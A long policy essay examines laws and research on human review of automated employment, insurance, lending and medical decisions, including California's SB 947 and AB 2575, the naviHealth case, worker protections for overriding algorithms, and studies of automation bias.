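The March 2026 version of the bill, described in the California Legislature's *SB 947 (McNerney)*, applied even when a system only assisted a decision, and it required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". By June the bill covered only decisions that relied primarily on a system, but it still required the investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). The signed law does not require an independent investigation. Press releases from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, changed in a similar way. His office promised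 "independent verification" when the Senate first approved the bill, but only "verification" in its release on final passage, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*.

California's privacy regulations are stricter here, because they require the reviewer to analyse both the output and other relevant information. Covered businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 when they use automated technology for significant decisions, including dismissals. If nobody meets the test for human involvement, the business must give notice in advance and generally let the person opt out or appeal to a human. Some employers will have to apply both these regulations and SB 947 to the same dismissal. A thorough reviewer can take the decision outside the privacy rules on automated decisions, but SB 947 still applies if the employer relied primarily on the score.

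### What the vetoed bill would have done

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required employers to tell workers about such systems at least 30 days before first using them, keep a list of every system in use, and inform job applicants. It would have covered independent contractors as well as employees, and barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input for employment decisions. Workers could have received a copy of twelve months of their own data.

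SB 947 dropped all of this. Without advance notice, workers have a harder time detecting a system that their employer doesn't admit to relying on. Because the bill doesn't cover contractors, drivers like those in the Uber cases would fall outside the law unless they count as employees.

But the signed law is stronger than SB 7 in two respects. SB 7 required a reviewer to examine the output and compile any other relevant information, but it didn't expressly forbid the employer from using an output the reviewer had found to be wrong. It also didn't shift the burden of proof.

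Employers objected to SB 7 mainly because of its breadth. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, put the possible cost at more than $1 billion, but that figure came from an opponent's analysis and concerned a much wider bill than the one Newsom vetoed. In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, Newsom criticised "unfocused notification requirements" that would reach even "the most innocuous tools", and pointed to the forthcoming privacy regulations.

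Narrowing the bill didn't win over its opponents. In June a business coalition predicted costly litigation for even the smallest employers and warned that the bill would discourage the use of tools that can reduce bias. The legislature then removed workers' right to sue. In August the Business Software Alliance welcomed that change but still opposed the bill. The Alliance argued that one dismissal could fall under several sets of California rules with different definitions, and that employers had no way to determine when reliance becomes "primary". It also pointed out that the privacy agency had considered covering outputs that were a "key factor" in a human decision, but had chosen the narrower test.

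The complaint about overlap is fair, especially for a small firm without lawyers. But the rule the privacy agency chose doesn't cover decisions by a manager who reads the file and still gives the score most of the weight. SB 947 at least requires the manager's employer to tell the employee.

### Two hundred dismissals in an afternoon

Suppose a company's software ranks its staff and proposes 200 dismissals. One manager approves all of them between one and five o'clock. The manager has access to every file, and could spend an average of 72 seconds on each. The result depends on where the company is and what the manager did with the time:

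| Rule | The manager opens no files | The manager spends 72 seconds on each file |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, so unlawful without an exception | Probably the same if the manager only confirms the ranking |
| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful involvement. Usually lawful under data protection law if the company provides the safeguards | Unclear, though heavy use of profiling counts against the company |
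| California privacy regulations | No human involvement, so notice and a right to opt out or appeal | Probably the same, unless the manager analysed other relevant information |
| California SB 947 | Unlawful, as sole reliance or for lack of corroboration | Possibly lawful if the manager checked the data behind each score and every employee gets a notice |

Access to the files isn't enough under any of these rules. It would count for more under Article 14 of the AI Act, which is mainly about being able to intervene.

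The company would struggle to use the GDPR's exceptions here. Employees are rarely free to refuse consent, and the company could have had people examine the cases. The proposed amendment would weaken the second point, but the company would still have to explain why ending a contract is necessary for performing it. If an outside vendor had calculated the rankings, it might also be answerable under the SCHUFA ruling, which covers scores used to end a contract. That would depend on whether the vendor was a controller, as SCHUFA was, or only processed data on the company's instructions.

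If the manager opens the files, the outcome under SB 947 is the least certain of the four. In 72 seconds, a manager can check that a number in a log matches one on a screen, which arguably counts as corroboration under the text. The Labor Commissioner could reply that this is too little time to find out whether an output is misleading. If the company lost, the civil penalty would be $100,000 at one violation per employee, or $200,000 if each missing notice counted separately. This is small for a company that expects to save 200 salaries, although punitive damages could add to it.

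The manager's afternoon may also come at the end of a longer process. Suppose eight supervisors had spent two weeks interviewing the employees on an original list of 260, removed 60 names, and written a page on each person who remained. The manager could then approve the 200 dismissals quickly, and they would have a good claim to be human decisions under all four rules. SB 947 might still require corroboration and notices, since the software chose the 260 people the supervisors investigated.

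## Are workers protected when they reject a recommendation?

All the legal tests for a human decision depend partly on whether the reviewer had the power to change the result. An employer can grant that power in writing and then set a target that disadvantages reviewers who use it.

A loan officer at the electrician's lender sees about 150 recommended refusals a month. If the head of consumer lending requires each officer's refusals to stay within 1 percent of the number the model recommends, the officer can override the model only once a month, because 1 percent of 150 is 1.5. An officer who uses that override for a baker on the third and reads about the electrician's hospital stay on the tenth has to choose between approving the electrician's loan and meeting the target.

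The target probably breaches the lender's duty under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act to give reviewers authority and support, even though the override button still works. But that breach alone doesn't protect an officer who misses the target from losing a bonus or a job.

### A target of 1 percent

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, reportedly set a target like this for staff who managed nursing-home stays. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) in a lawsuit against the company, it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers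 run as an alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the algorithm in 2023 for the health news site STAT. Their first story, excerpted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, began with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying because it had concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone.

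In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the range to 1 percent, according to internal documents that STAT obtained and a news report in the AI Incident Database describes. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, whom naviHealth fired in 2023, told STAT, "I'm not an advocate, I'm just a moneymaker for this company" (from a second report in the AI Incident Database).

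For a projection of 16.6 days, 3 percent is half a day and 1 percent is four hours, so a case manager who gave Walter one extra day would have been well outside either range. However, STAT's own account of the series, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls the 1 percent an "overall target", which suggests that a short stay for one patient could offset a long stay for another. This would give case managers a little more freedom. Fifty patients with projections like Walter's would have 830 projected days in total, so the group could exceed its projection by about eight days. One patient who needed nine more days would put the group over the target, unless the case manager sent another patient home early.

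UnitedHealth replied that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage determinations, according to Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*. Even if this is true, it doesn't answer STAT's findings about the staff, because an employer can leave every decision to a person and still punish people who depart from the tool's recommendations.

The evidence on the targets is fairly good because it comes from the company's documents, but the evidence on dismissals seems to depend more on former employees, who may have grievances. The lawsuit adds little independent support, since the complaint cites STAT on both points.

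### The Lokken lawsuit

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a Minnesota federal court on 14 November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and fractured his leg and ankle. He spent more than a month without physical activity while the fractures healed, then began physical therapy. UnitedHealthcare covered his care from 1 to 20 July, then stopped on the grounds that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary".

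His therapist's notes recorded paralysis or weakness. The family alleges that the company did not review those records before it ended his coverage. The company rejected their appeal, saying he could feed himself and needed little help with washing. The family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

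The best-known claim in the case, that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, comes from the complaint's allegation that more than 90 percent of the denials patients challenged were reversed. That figure doesn't measure the algorithm's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a reversal shows that the denial was wrong but not whether the algorithm or a person caused the mistake.

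The plaintiffs also claim that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Their footnote cites a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which is a different market. For Medicare Advantage, HEALTH CARE un-covered puts the figure at about 12 percent. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023, and they overturned more than 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed. If these figures are right, about 10 percent of all denials proved to be wrong, which is still alarming but far below a 90 percent error rate. Nobody tested the 88 percent that patients did not appeal.

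No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the families' breach-of-contract claims to proceed, ruling that federal law did not displace them. These claims concern the company's promises about how it would make coverage decisions, so it matters whether its staff really exercised judgement. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information on how it built nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. By October 2026 the case was moving toward a decision on whether the families can represent other patients.

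The case managers are not plaintiffs, so even if the families won everything they ask for, the court would not have decided whether naviHealth was allowed to fire Lynch.

### Blamed for following, punished for overriding

Liz Ortega, a member of the California Assembly, told Capitol Weekly in *AB 2575* that health workers are in a "double bind". A worker who follows a wrong output is blamed, and one who overrides it risks retaliation.

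A real case from medicine helps explain why the second risk may matter more. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), a hospital trained models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to identify the new patients in most danger. Testing exposed a fault in one of the most accurate models, which recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients because those in the data had died less often than other patients. They had survived because hospitals automatically gave them more intensive care.

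Suppose a hospital hasn't noticed a flaw in its model, and the model recommends sending home an asthmatic woman with pneumonia. If her doctor agrees and she dies, the hospital can argue that any doctor should know how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics. If the doctor keeps her in and she recovers, nobody can prove that she would have died at home. The records show only that the doctor overrode the model and that she occupied a bed for six nights.

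A good override often leaves no evidence of the harm it prevented, while its downsides show up in the figures immediately. A doctor who follows bad advice will usually get away with it, because most patients recover anyway. Someone who cares mainly about keeping their job would follow the model in all but the most obvious cases of error, even without an explicit target for doing so.

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. The term describes the first half of this bind, but it only partly fits the nH Predict case. If STAT's account is right, the case managers did have little control. But the families sued the companies, and nobody seems to have publicly held a case manager responsible for sending a patient home too soon. The reported punishments were for departing from the algorithm.

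UnitedHealth's reply could still bring the case closer to Elish's description. If the tool is only a guide, someone at the company must have made each decision to stop paying. Using this defence at trial would direct attention to the company's staff, although the company's targets would then be relevant to how freely they decided. Elish's term fits better where a company can escape liability altogether by pointing to a worker who failed to intervene. A California bill, AB 2575, tried to prevent this.

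### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union has the clearest rule protecting people who override an automated system, but it applies only to platform work, which is work found through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to give the staff who oversee their automated systems the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects those staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their oversight work.

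Article 11 protects the platform workers affected by the decisions, who can get a human to review significant ones and can contest the result. The directive also bans what Human Rights Watch (2026) calls "firing by algorithm".

Articles 10 and 11 depend on each other. Suppose one of Uber's reviewers in Kraków examines a fraud flag against a driver, finds that a road closure explains the strange route, and restores the account. Article 11 lets the driver request this review. Without Article 10, the company could penalise the reviewer for reinstating too many drivers, and the next driver's review would be worth much less.

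But a directive is addressed to member states, so the reviewer normally needs a national law before relying on this protection against a private company. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass one. As of late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch. Eight others, including Germany, had not published a draft. Poland was not among the three, so the reviewer in Kraków would have had to wait.

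On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported. The Commission can take states that don't to the EU Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for passing its whistleblower law too late. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

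The directive would not protect the loan officer even if every country adopted it, and the AI Act has no equivalent rule against dismissing someone for overriding a recommendation.

### Two American bills

In the United States, two recent proposals would have protected health workers who override AI. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal one, the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in October 2025. Under the bill, an employer could not take adverse action against a health professional for overriding an AI output when the professional judged this appropriate for the patient. Adverse action includes dismissal, a poor evaluation, a worse schedule, a missed promotion or a retaliatory investigation.

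The bill defines health professionals to include people who determine coverage for a health plan. It could have protected naviHealth's case managers if their work counted as determining coverage. Announcing a 1 percent target would not by itself have violated the ban on retaliation, but giving a case manager a poor evaluation for missing the target because they overrode recommendations probably would have.

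A worker, or a union on the worker's behalf, could complain to the Department of Labor, which could impose a penalty of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times as much for repeat violations. The worker could also sue in federal court, which could order temporary reinstatement while the case was pending. Reinstatement matters because a worker without a salary may not be able to wait two years for a judgment.

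AB 2575, which Ortega introduced in California in February 2026, took a different approach by protecting workers who relied on an AI output as well as those who overrode one. It also limited what developers and hospitals could argue in court when a patient was harmed. The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored it.

The bills differed in several other respects:

| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 (text of April 2026) |
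|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Health professionals, including those who determine coverage for insurers | Workers who provide direct patient care |
| Protected choice | Overriding an output | Overriding or relying on an output |
| When retaliation is unlawful | The employer acts because of the override | The employer acts "based solely" on the override or reliance |
| Where the worker can complain | Department of Labor or federal court | State Labor Commissioner |
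| Blaming the clinician who failed to override | Not addressed | Doesn't end the liability of a developer or deployer |
| Limits | No protection from malpractice claims | Duty to meet the standard of care remains |

The federal bill would also require employers to have a policy that prohibits sharing data on how often an identifiable professional overrides AI outputs, except to inform a patient or in legal proceedings. This is presumably meant to stop managers from ranking nurses by how often they follow the AI. But the bill doesn't define "sharing", so it's unclear whether a ward manager could see the figures for one nurse. If not, a hospital might have trouble noticing that the nurse dismisses every alert without examining the patient. The bill does let hospitals review how well an AI system performs, and they could still study overrides across a large group.

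### Who pays when nobody overrides

The part of AB 2575 about court cases concerned "superseding cause". Someone who carelessly causes harm normally has to pay for it, but a defendant can sometimes avoid paying by showing that another person's later act was so significant that it broke the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

If the doctor in the earlier example follows the model's advice to send asthmatics with pneumonia home and the patient dies, her family might sue the developer and the hospital. Both could argue that the doctor should have overridden the recommendation, and that the failure to do so, rather than anything they did, legally caused her death. If the court accepts this argument, the developer owes nothing for the model's recommendation.

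AB 2575 would have stopped both defendants from making this argument, so a clinician's mistake could not have ended a company's liability altogether. The defendants could still have presented other evidence about causation and about how much of the fault was the doctor's. A jury might then have put 30 percent of the fault on the doctor and divided the rest between the developer and the hospital. The bill would not have made clinicians immune, and a company with a good case could still have shifted much of the blame to them.

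California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Together, the two rules would have prevented defendants from using the two easiest explanations, that the machine acted by itself and that the human should have stopped it. Hospitals would have had a stronger reason to check a model before buying it. Developers would have had a reason to warn users about known weaknesses, since a jury could count the warning in their favour when dividing the fault.

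### The case against AB 2575

The opponents included the California Hospital Association, the state's Chamber of Commerce and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. The medical association opposed the bill even though it would have protected many doctors too. In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition objected that the bill would overwhelm clinicians with disclosures, create "perverse liability incentives" and make it harder to oversee the quality of care. The bill would have covered basic medication alerts that hospitals had used successfully for years.

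David Simon of the hospital association raised the most direct objection to the protection from retaliation. He read it as a rule that would have shielded a clinician from remedial action after overriding a tool and harming a patient. California's Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and social workers, had recorded a similar worry in its *Bill Analysis* (2026). Its policy committee noted at an April meeting that the protection might go too far and place all responsibility on the employer.

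That was a reasonable objection to the early text. The legislature then amended the text to bar retaliation "based solely" on an override, and added that workers still had to meet the standard of care. Under the new wording, a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for failing to examine a patient, whether or not she had also overridden an alert. Simon's objection was weaker by the time he made it in August, after these changes. The bill's cost was a separate issue, as the Labor Commissioner's office alone expected to spend $3 million to $7 million a year on it.

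The nurses answered that questioning a recommendation is already part of their job. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that nurses have a duty to alert doctors and the hospital when they believe something would not benefit a patient. She added that nurses often can't double-check an AI tool because they don't know what data went into it, which is why the bill required hospitals to tell staff about a tool's inputs, intended use and known limits. Ortega replied to Simon that health workers would still have to follow the standard of care.

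Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026, the same day he signed AB 1979, which requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. According to Holland & Knight, he objected that the "solely based on" standard was impractical as a rule of evidence and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge whether a worker had met clinical standards of care. He praised AB 2575's goals and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

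The first reason is strong, but it supports more protection than the bill offered. The legislature had added "solely" to reassure critics, and the word made the protection hard to use. Suppose a hospital fires a nurse who overrode twelve discharge recommendations in a month, and the dismissal letter also mentions two late arrivals. The nurse would have to prove that the late arrivals played no part in the decision, and most employers could find a second reason of this kind.

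The second reason is only partly convincing. The Commissioner would have struggled to decide whether an asthmatic patient needed to stay in hospital. But most retaliation cases depend on why the employer acted, and a labour official can investigate that without medical training. Suppose a hospital dismissed the nurse with twelve overrides, giving lateness as the reason, but kept a colleague who had been late nine times and had never overridden a recommendation. That comparison would be evidence about the hospital's motive, whatever the right treatment was. The legislature could let the Commissioner ask a licensing board for an opinion in cases that do depend on medical judgment.

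Clinicians in California will therefore have a law that protects their ability to disagree with AI, but no law specifically to protect their jobs when they do. Other employment laws may still help some of them.

### What a working right would contain

The naviHealth case suggests that a ban on firing workers who override recommendations is not enough. A company can discourage overrides through bonuses, evaluations and schedules, so the protection has to cover these too, as the federal bill does. It should also bar targets for how often workers agree with the system. Otherwise workers have to miss the target and be penalized before they can complain, and most will prefer to meet it. Employers could still set targets for outcomes, such as the share of patients who return to hospital.

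Workers also need a realistic standard of proof. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the federal bill uses the standard from a law on aviation whistleblowers. The worker has to show that the override contributed to the employer's decision, and the employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the override. The nurse with two late arrivals would have a good chance of winning, though a hospital that routinely dismisses people for two late arrivals could still defend itself.

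The protection should extend to workers who follow a recommendation in good faith, provided they considered it properly. If only workers who override are protected, a nervous clinician may override a good recommendation to avoid blame, which would be no better for the patient. The organisations that chose and built the system should remain liable for its faults, or they will have less reason to fix errors that somebody else is supposed to catch.

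Employers can still hold workers responsible for carelessness. They can fairly judge an override by what the worker checked and knew at the time, but not by the result alone. Suppose one loan officer reads the electrician's accounts, confirms the hospital stay and the full order book, and approves the loan. Eight months later the electrician defaults. Another officer approves a different applicant without opening the file, and that applicant repays every instalment. Only the second officer deserves a warning, even though the first officer's loan lost money.

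The same standard should apply when an officer agrees with the model. An officer who accepts forty recommended refusals without opening a file has been as careless as the one who overrode the model and approved a loan without reading the file. A lender that disciplines only careless overrides is enforcing obedience to the model, even if its policy says otherwise.

Some overrides are wrong for reasons other than carelessness. An officer might approve loans for friends, or reverse refusals only for applicants of one nationality. The lender should act on these overrides even if the officer has justified each one persuasively in writing. It may also restrict an officer's power to override if they repeatedly show bad judgement even after training, as it would for an officer who made poor decisions without a model.

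A case manager at an insurer could work under the same rules. Suppose she extends a stay beyond the 17th day because the therapist noted that the patient can't yet climb the stairs to her apartment. To discipline the case manager, the insurer should have to identify something she failed to check, such as whether the building has a lift. The algorithm's projection of 16.6 days would not be a sufficient reason.

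## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Protecting people who override a system helps only if they notice when it is wrong, and often they don't. One major cause is automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues in a discussion of hiring software. Mosier and her colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the system didn't alert them to it.

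A loan officer makes an error of commission if they read about the electrician's hospital stay but still let the refusal go out because the model put the risk of default at 9 percent. An error of omission could happen if the model scores another applicant at 3 percent and the officer trusts the low score, so doesn't check the forged bank statements in the file, whose totals don't add up. If the lender sends only refusals to its officers, nobody will open that second file.

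Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had only the instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, people who relied on it were more likely to miss the event than people who had only the instruments. When it gave a wrong instruction, some obeyed even though their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes the researchers' view that automated cues seem to make people less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they have.

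Physicians also followed wrong advice from early medical software. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33 to 48 percent of cases. In a 2003 study of electrocardiograms, physicians were more accurate with correct advice than with none, but far less accurate when the advice was wrong. Diagnostic software has improved greatly since then, so these figures are out of date, but people still follow wrong advice in newer experiments.

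### An accurate system is harder to improve

Two figures determine whether a reviewer makes decisions more accurate. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Suppose a loan officer has a catch rate of 60 percent and a false override rate of 5 percent. The result for 1,000 files depends on how good the model is:

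| Model's accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Errors the officer catches | Errors the officer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 98% | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

With the weakest model, the officer removes two-fifths of the errors. With the best one, the same officer nearly triples them, because there are few errors to find and many correct recommendations to spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

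catch rate × share of recommendations that are wrong > false override rate × share that are correct.

With a model that is 98 percent accurate, this officer could wrongly override at most 1.2 percent of the correct recommendations before review did more harm than good. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. A hospital, for example, might accept several unnecessary scans to avoid one missed stroke. But the calculation shows why a reviewer who was useful last year can make results worse after the provider improves the model.

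The ideal reviewer rejects the wrong recommendations and accepts the rest, so that person and system together outperform either one alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and consider it more demanding than only detecting errors.

### A heart-sound system that got worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system failing. Its 48 participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the system's help. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

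The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation. They then presented the recordings in four blocks of ten, in which the system's recommendations were right 90, 60, 50 and finally 0 percent of the time. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

In the first block, participants classified 81 percent of the recordings correctly. They would have reached 90 percent by always agreeing with the system. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58 percent. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58 percent of the system's mistakes. Random guessing would have caught about 50 percent.

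In the second and third blocks, participants did better than the system, so they were catching some of its mistakes. But they did worse than doctors working without it. The researchers could measure this because half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation. These first answers didn't get significantly less accurate over the four blocks. Participants lost accuracy afterwards, when they saw the recommendation and gave up correct answers.

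The doctors' confidence in their first answers also fell, and sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led doctors to question themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 reported noticing the decline.

A system that goes from excellent to always wrong within 40 cases is unusual, and the mismatched pictures may have confused people in the last block. Participants also had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. But they weren't facing a full waiting room or tired from a night shift, so in some respects the experiment may overstate how well reviewers perform.

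This makes it hard to rely on individual reviewers to detect drift. A doctor sees a few dozen outputs and doesn't usually learn straight away which were wrong. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers, who can track thousands of outputs, are probably better placed to notice drift. The lender's three months of wrong refusals were a similar problem.

### Knee scans and mammograms

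Reviewers did much better with a system that worked well throughout. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for torn ligaments in 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. Average accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without the AI to 96.4 percent with it.

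The clinicians still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings with AI. In 132 of these, or 45.5 percent, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave the wrong answer after seeing its wrong diagnosis. Wang and colleagues attribute these mistakes to automation bias. The percentage is high partly because the AI left fewer mistakes of other kinds. It corrected 833 wrong diagnoses, about six for every one it caused.

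The published counts also make it possible to work out roughly how the clinicians handled right and wrong advice:

| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI diagnosed correctly (91% of readings) | 88% right | 99% right |
| Scans the AI diagnosed wrongly (9% of readings) | 77% right | 67% right |

The AI made clinicians less accurate on the scans it got wrong, but they still diagnosed two-thirds of those scans correctly, and they almost never rejected its correct diagnoses. As a result, clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone, even though the AI alone was right 91 percent of the time. The clinicians could improve on the AI's results because the two tended to make mistakes on different scans.

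Senior specialists gained least, going from 96.5 to 98.2 percent, while clinicians without training in sports medicine went from 79.0 to 95.5 percent. None of the 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed believed the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious.

The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse when given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

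The researchers had invented the suggestions and made almost a third of the later ones wrong, so 20 percent isn't an estimate of what happens in a clinic. Rating a mammogram also involves finer distinctions than judging whether a ligament is torn, which may have made a suggested category easier to accept. In both experiments, experience gave people only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

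### Overseers who bring their own bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

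Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Some professionals decided alone. Others got advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told those with advice which AI it came from.

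The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They favoured women when they decided alone but discriminated against them when they used the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender preference but not the nationality bias, which came partly from the professionals themselves. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones.

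Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a system's advice even when it is good. A reviewer can therefore reject a system's advice much of the time and still be influenced by its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up over many decisions.

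The experiment's payment rule is a weakness because it rewarded professionals for choosing people who performed well and gave them no financial reason to treat applicants fairly. But employers often set the same incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and weren't inclined to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A lender that wants its officers to look for discrimination would have to tell them so and stop penalising them for the time it takes.

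### Reviewing the output of language models

Language models give reasons along with their answers, and reviewers can discuss a case with them. This may make errors easier to find, but fluent reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In a randomised trial published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through written cases with either GPT-4 or conventional resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 74 percent, a statistically insignificant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* cites such results as evidence that doctors often dismiss correct advice in favour of their first impressions.

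GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later trials have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a September 2026 study, reports that a later randomised trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in how doctors managed patients. Other work suggests larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or the model is part of a collaborative process. The study's own copilot made suggestions by voice during simulated consultations, and the researchers again saw signs of overreliance.

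A 2026 randomised trial in cardiology is the best evidence so far that experts can supervise a language model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists who used a model called AMIE to assess complex cases identified most of its hallucinations, or made-up details. Together, the cardiologists and the model made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex or mentioning a feature that wasn't in the scan report. AMIE usually corrected them when a cardiologist asked.

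The cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of the model's responses. That figure comes from their own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed. Errors are also easier to catch here because a cardiologist can compare a claim about a scan with the scan report. A loan officer whose model estimates a 9 percent chance of default has no document that gives the true figure.

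Inexperienced reviewers benefit more from good advice than experts do, but they may also be harmed more by bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that much of the gain disappeared when the model gave biased answers. Employers tend to assign routine review to junior staff, who may follow the model's mistakes. Experts who could catch those mistakes cost more and gain less from the model's help.

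### What happened in real workplaces

Experiments can't reproduce the pressure or the local knowledge of an actual job. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. The researchers found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

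Hotline staff had an advantage over the participants in the heart-sound experiment because they knew what the caller had said. They could see when a low score didn't fit a report of a child with unexplained bruises.

In a 2023 study, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined bail judges who could override an algorithm that assessed the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Because researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, they used statistical methods to estimate it. They concluded that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

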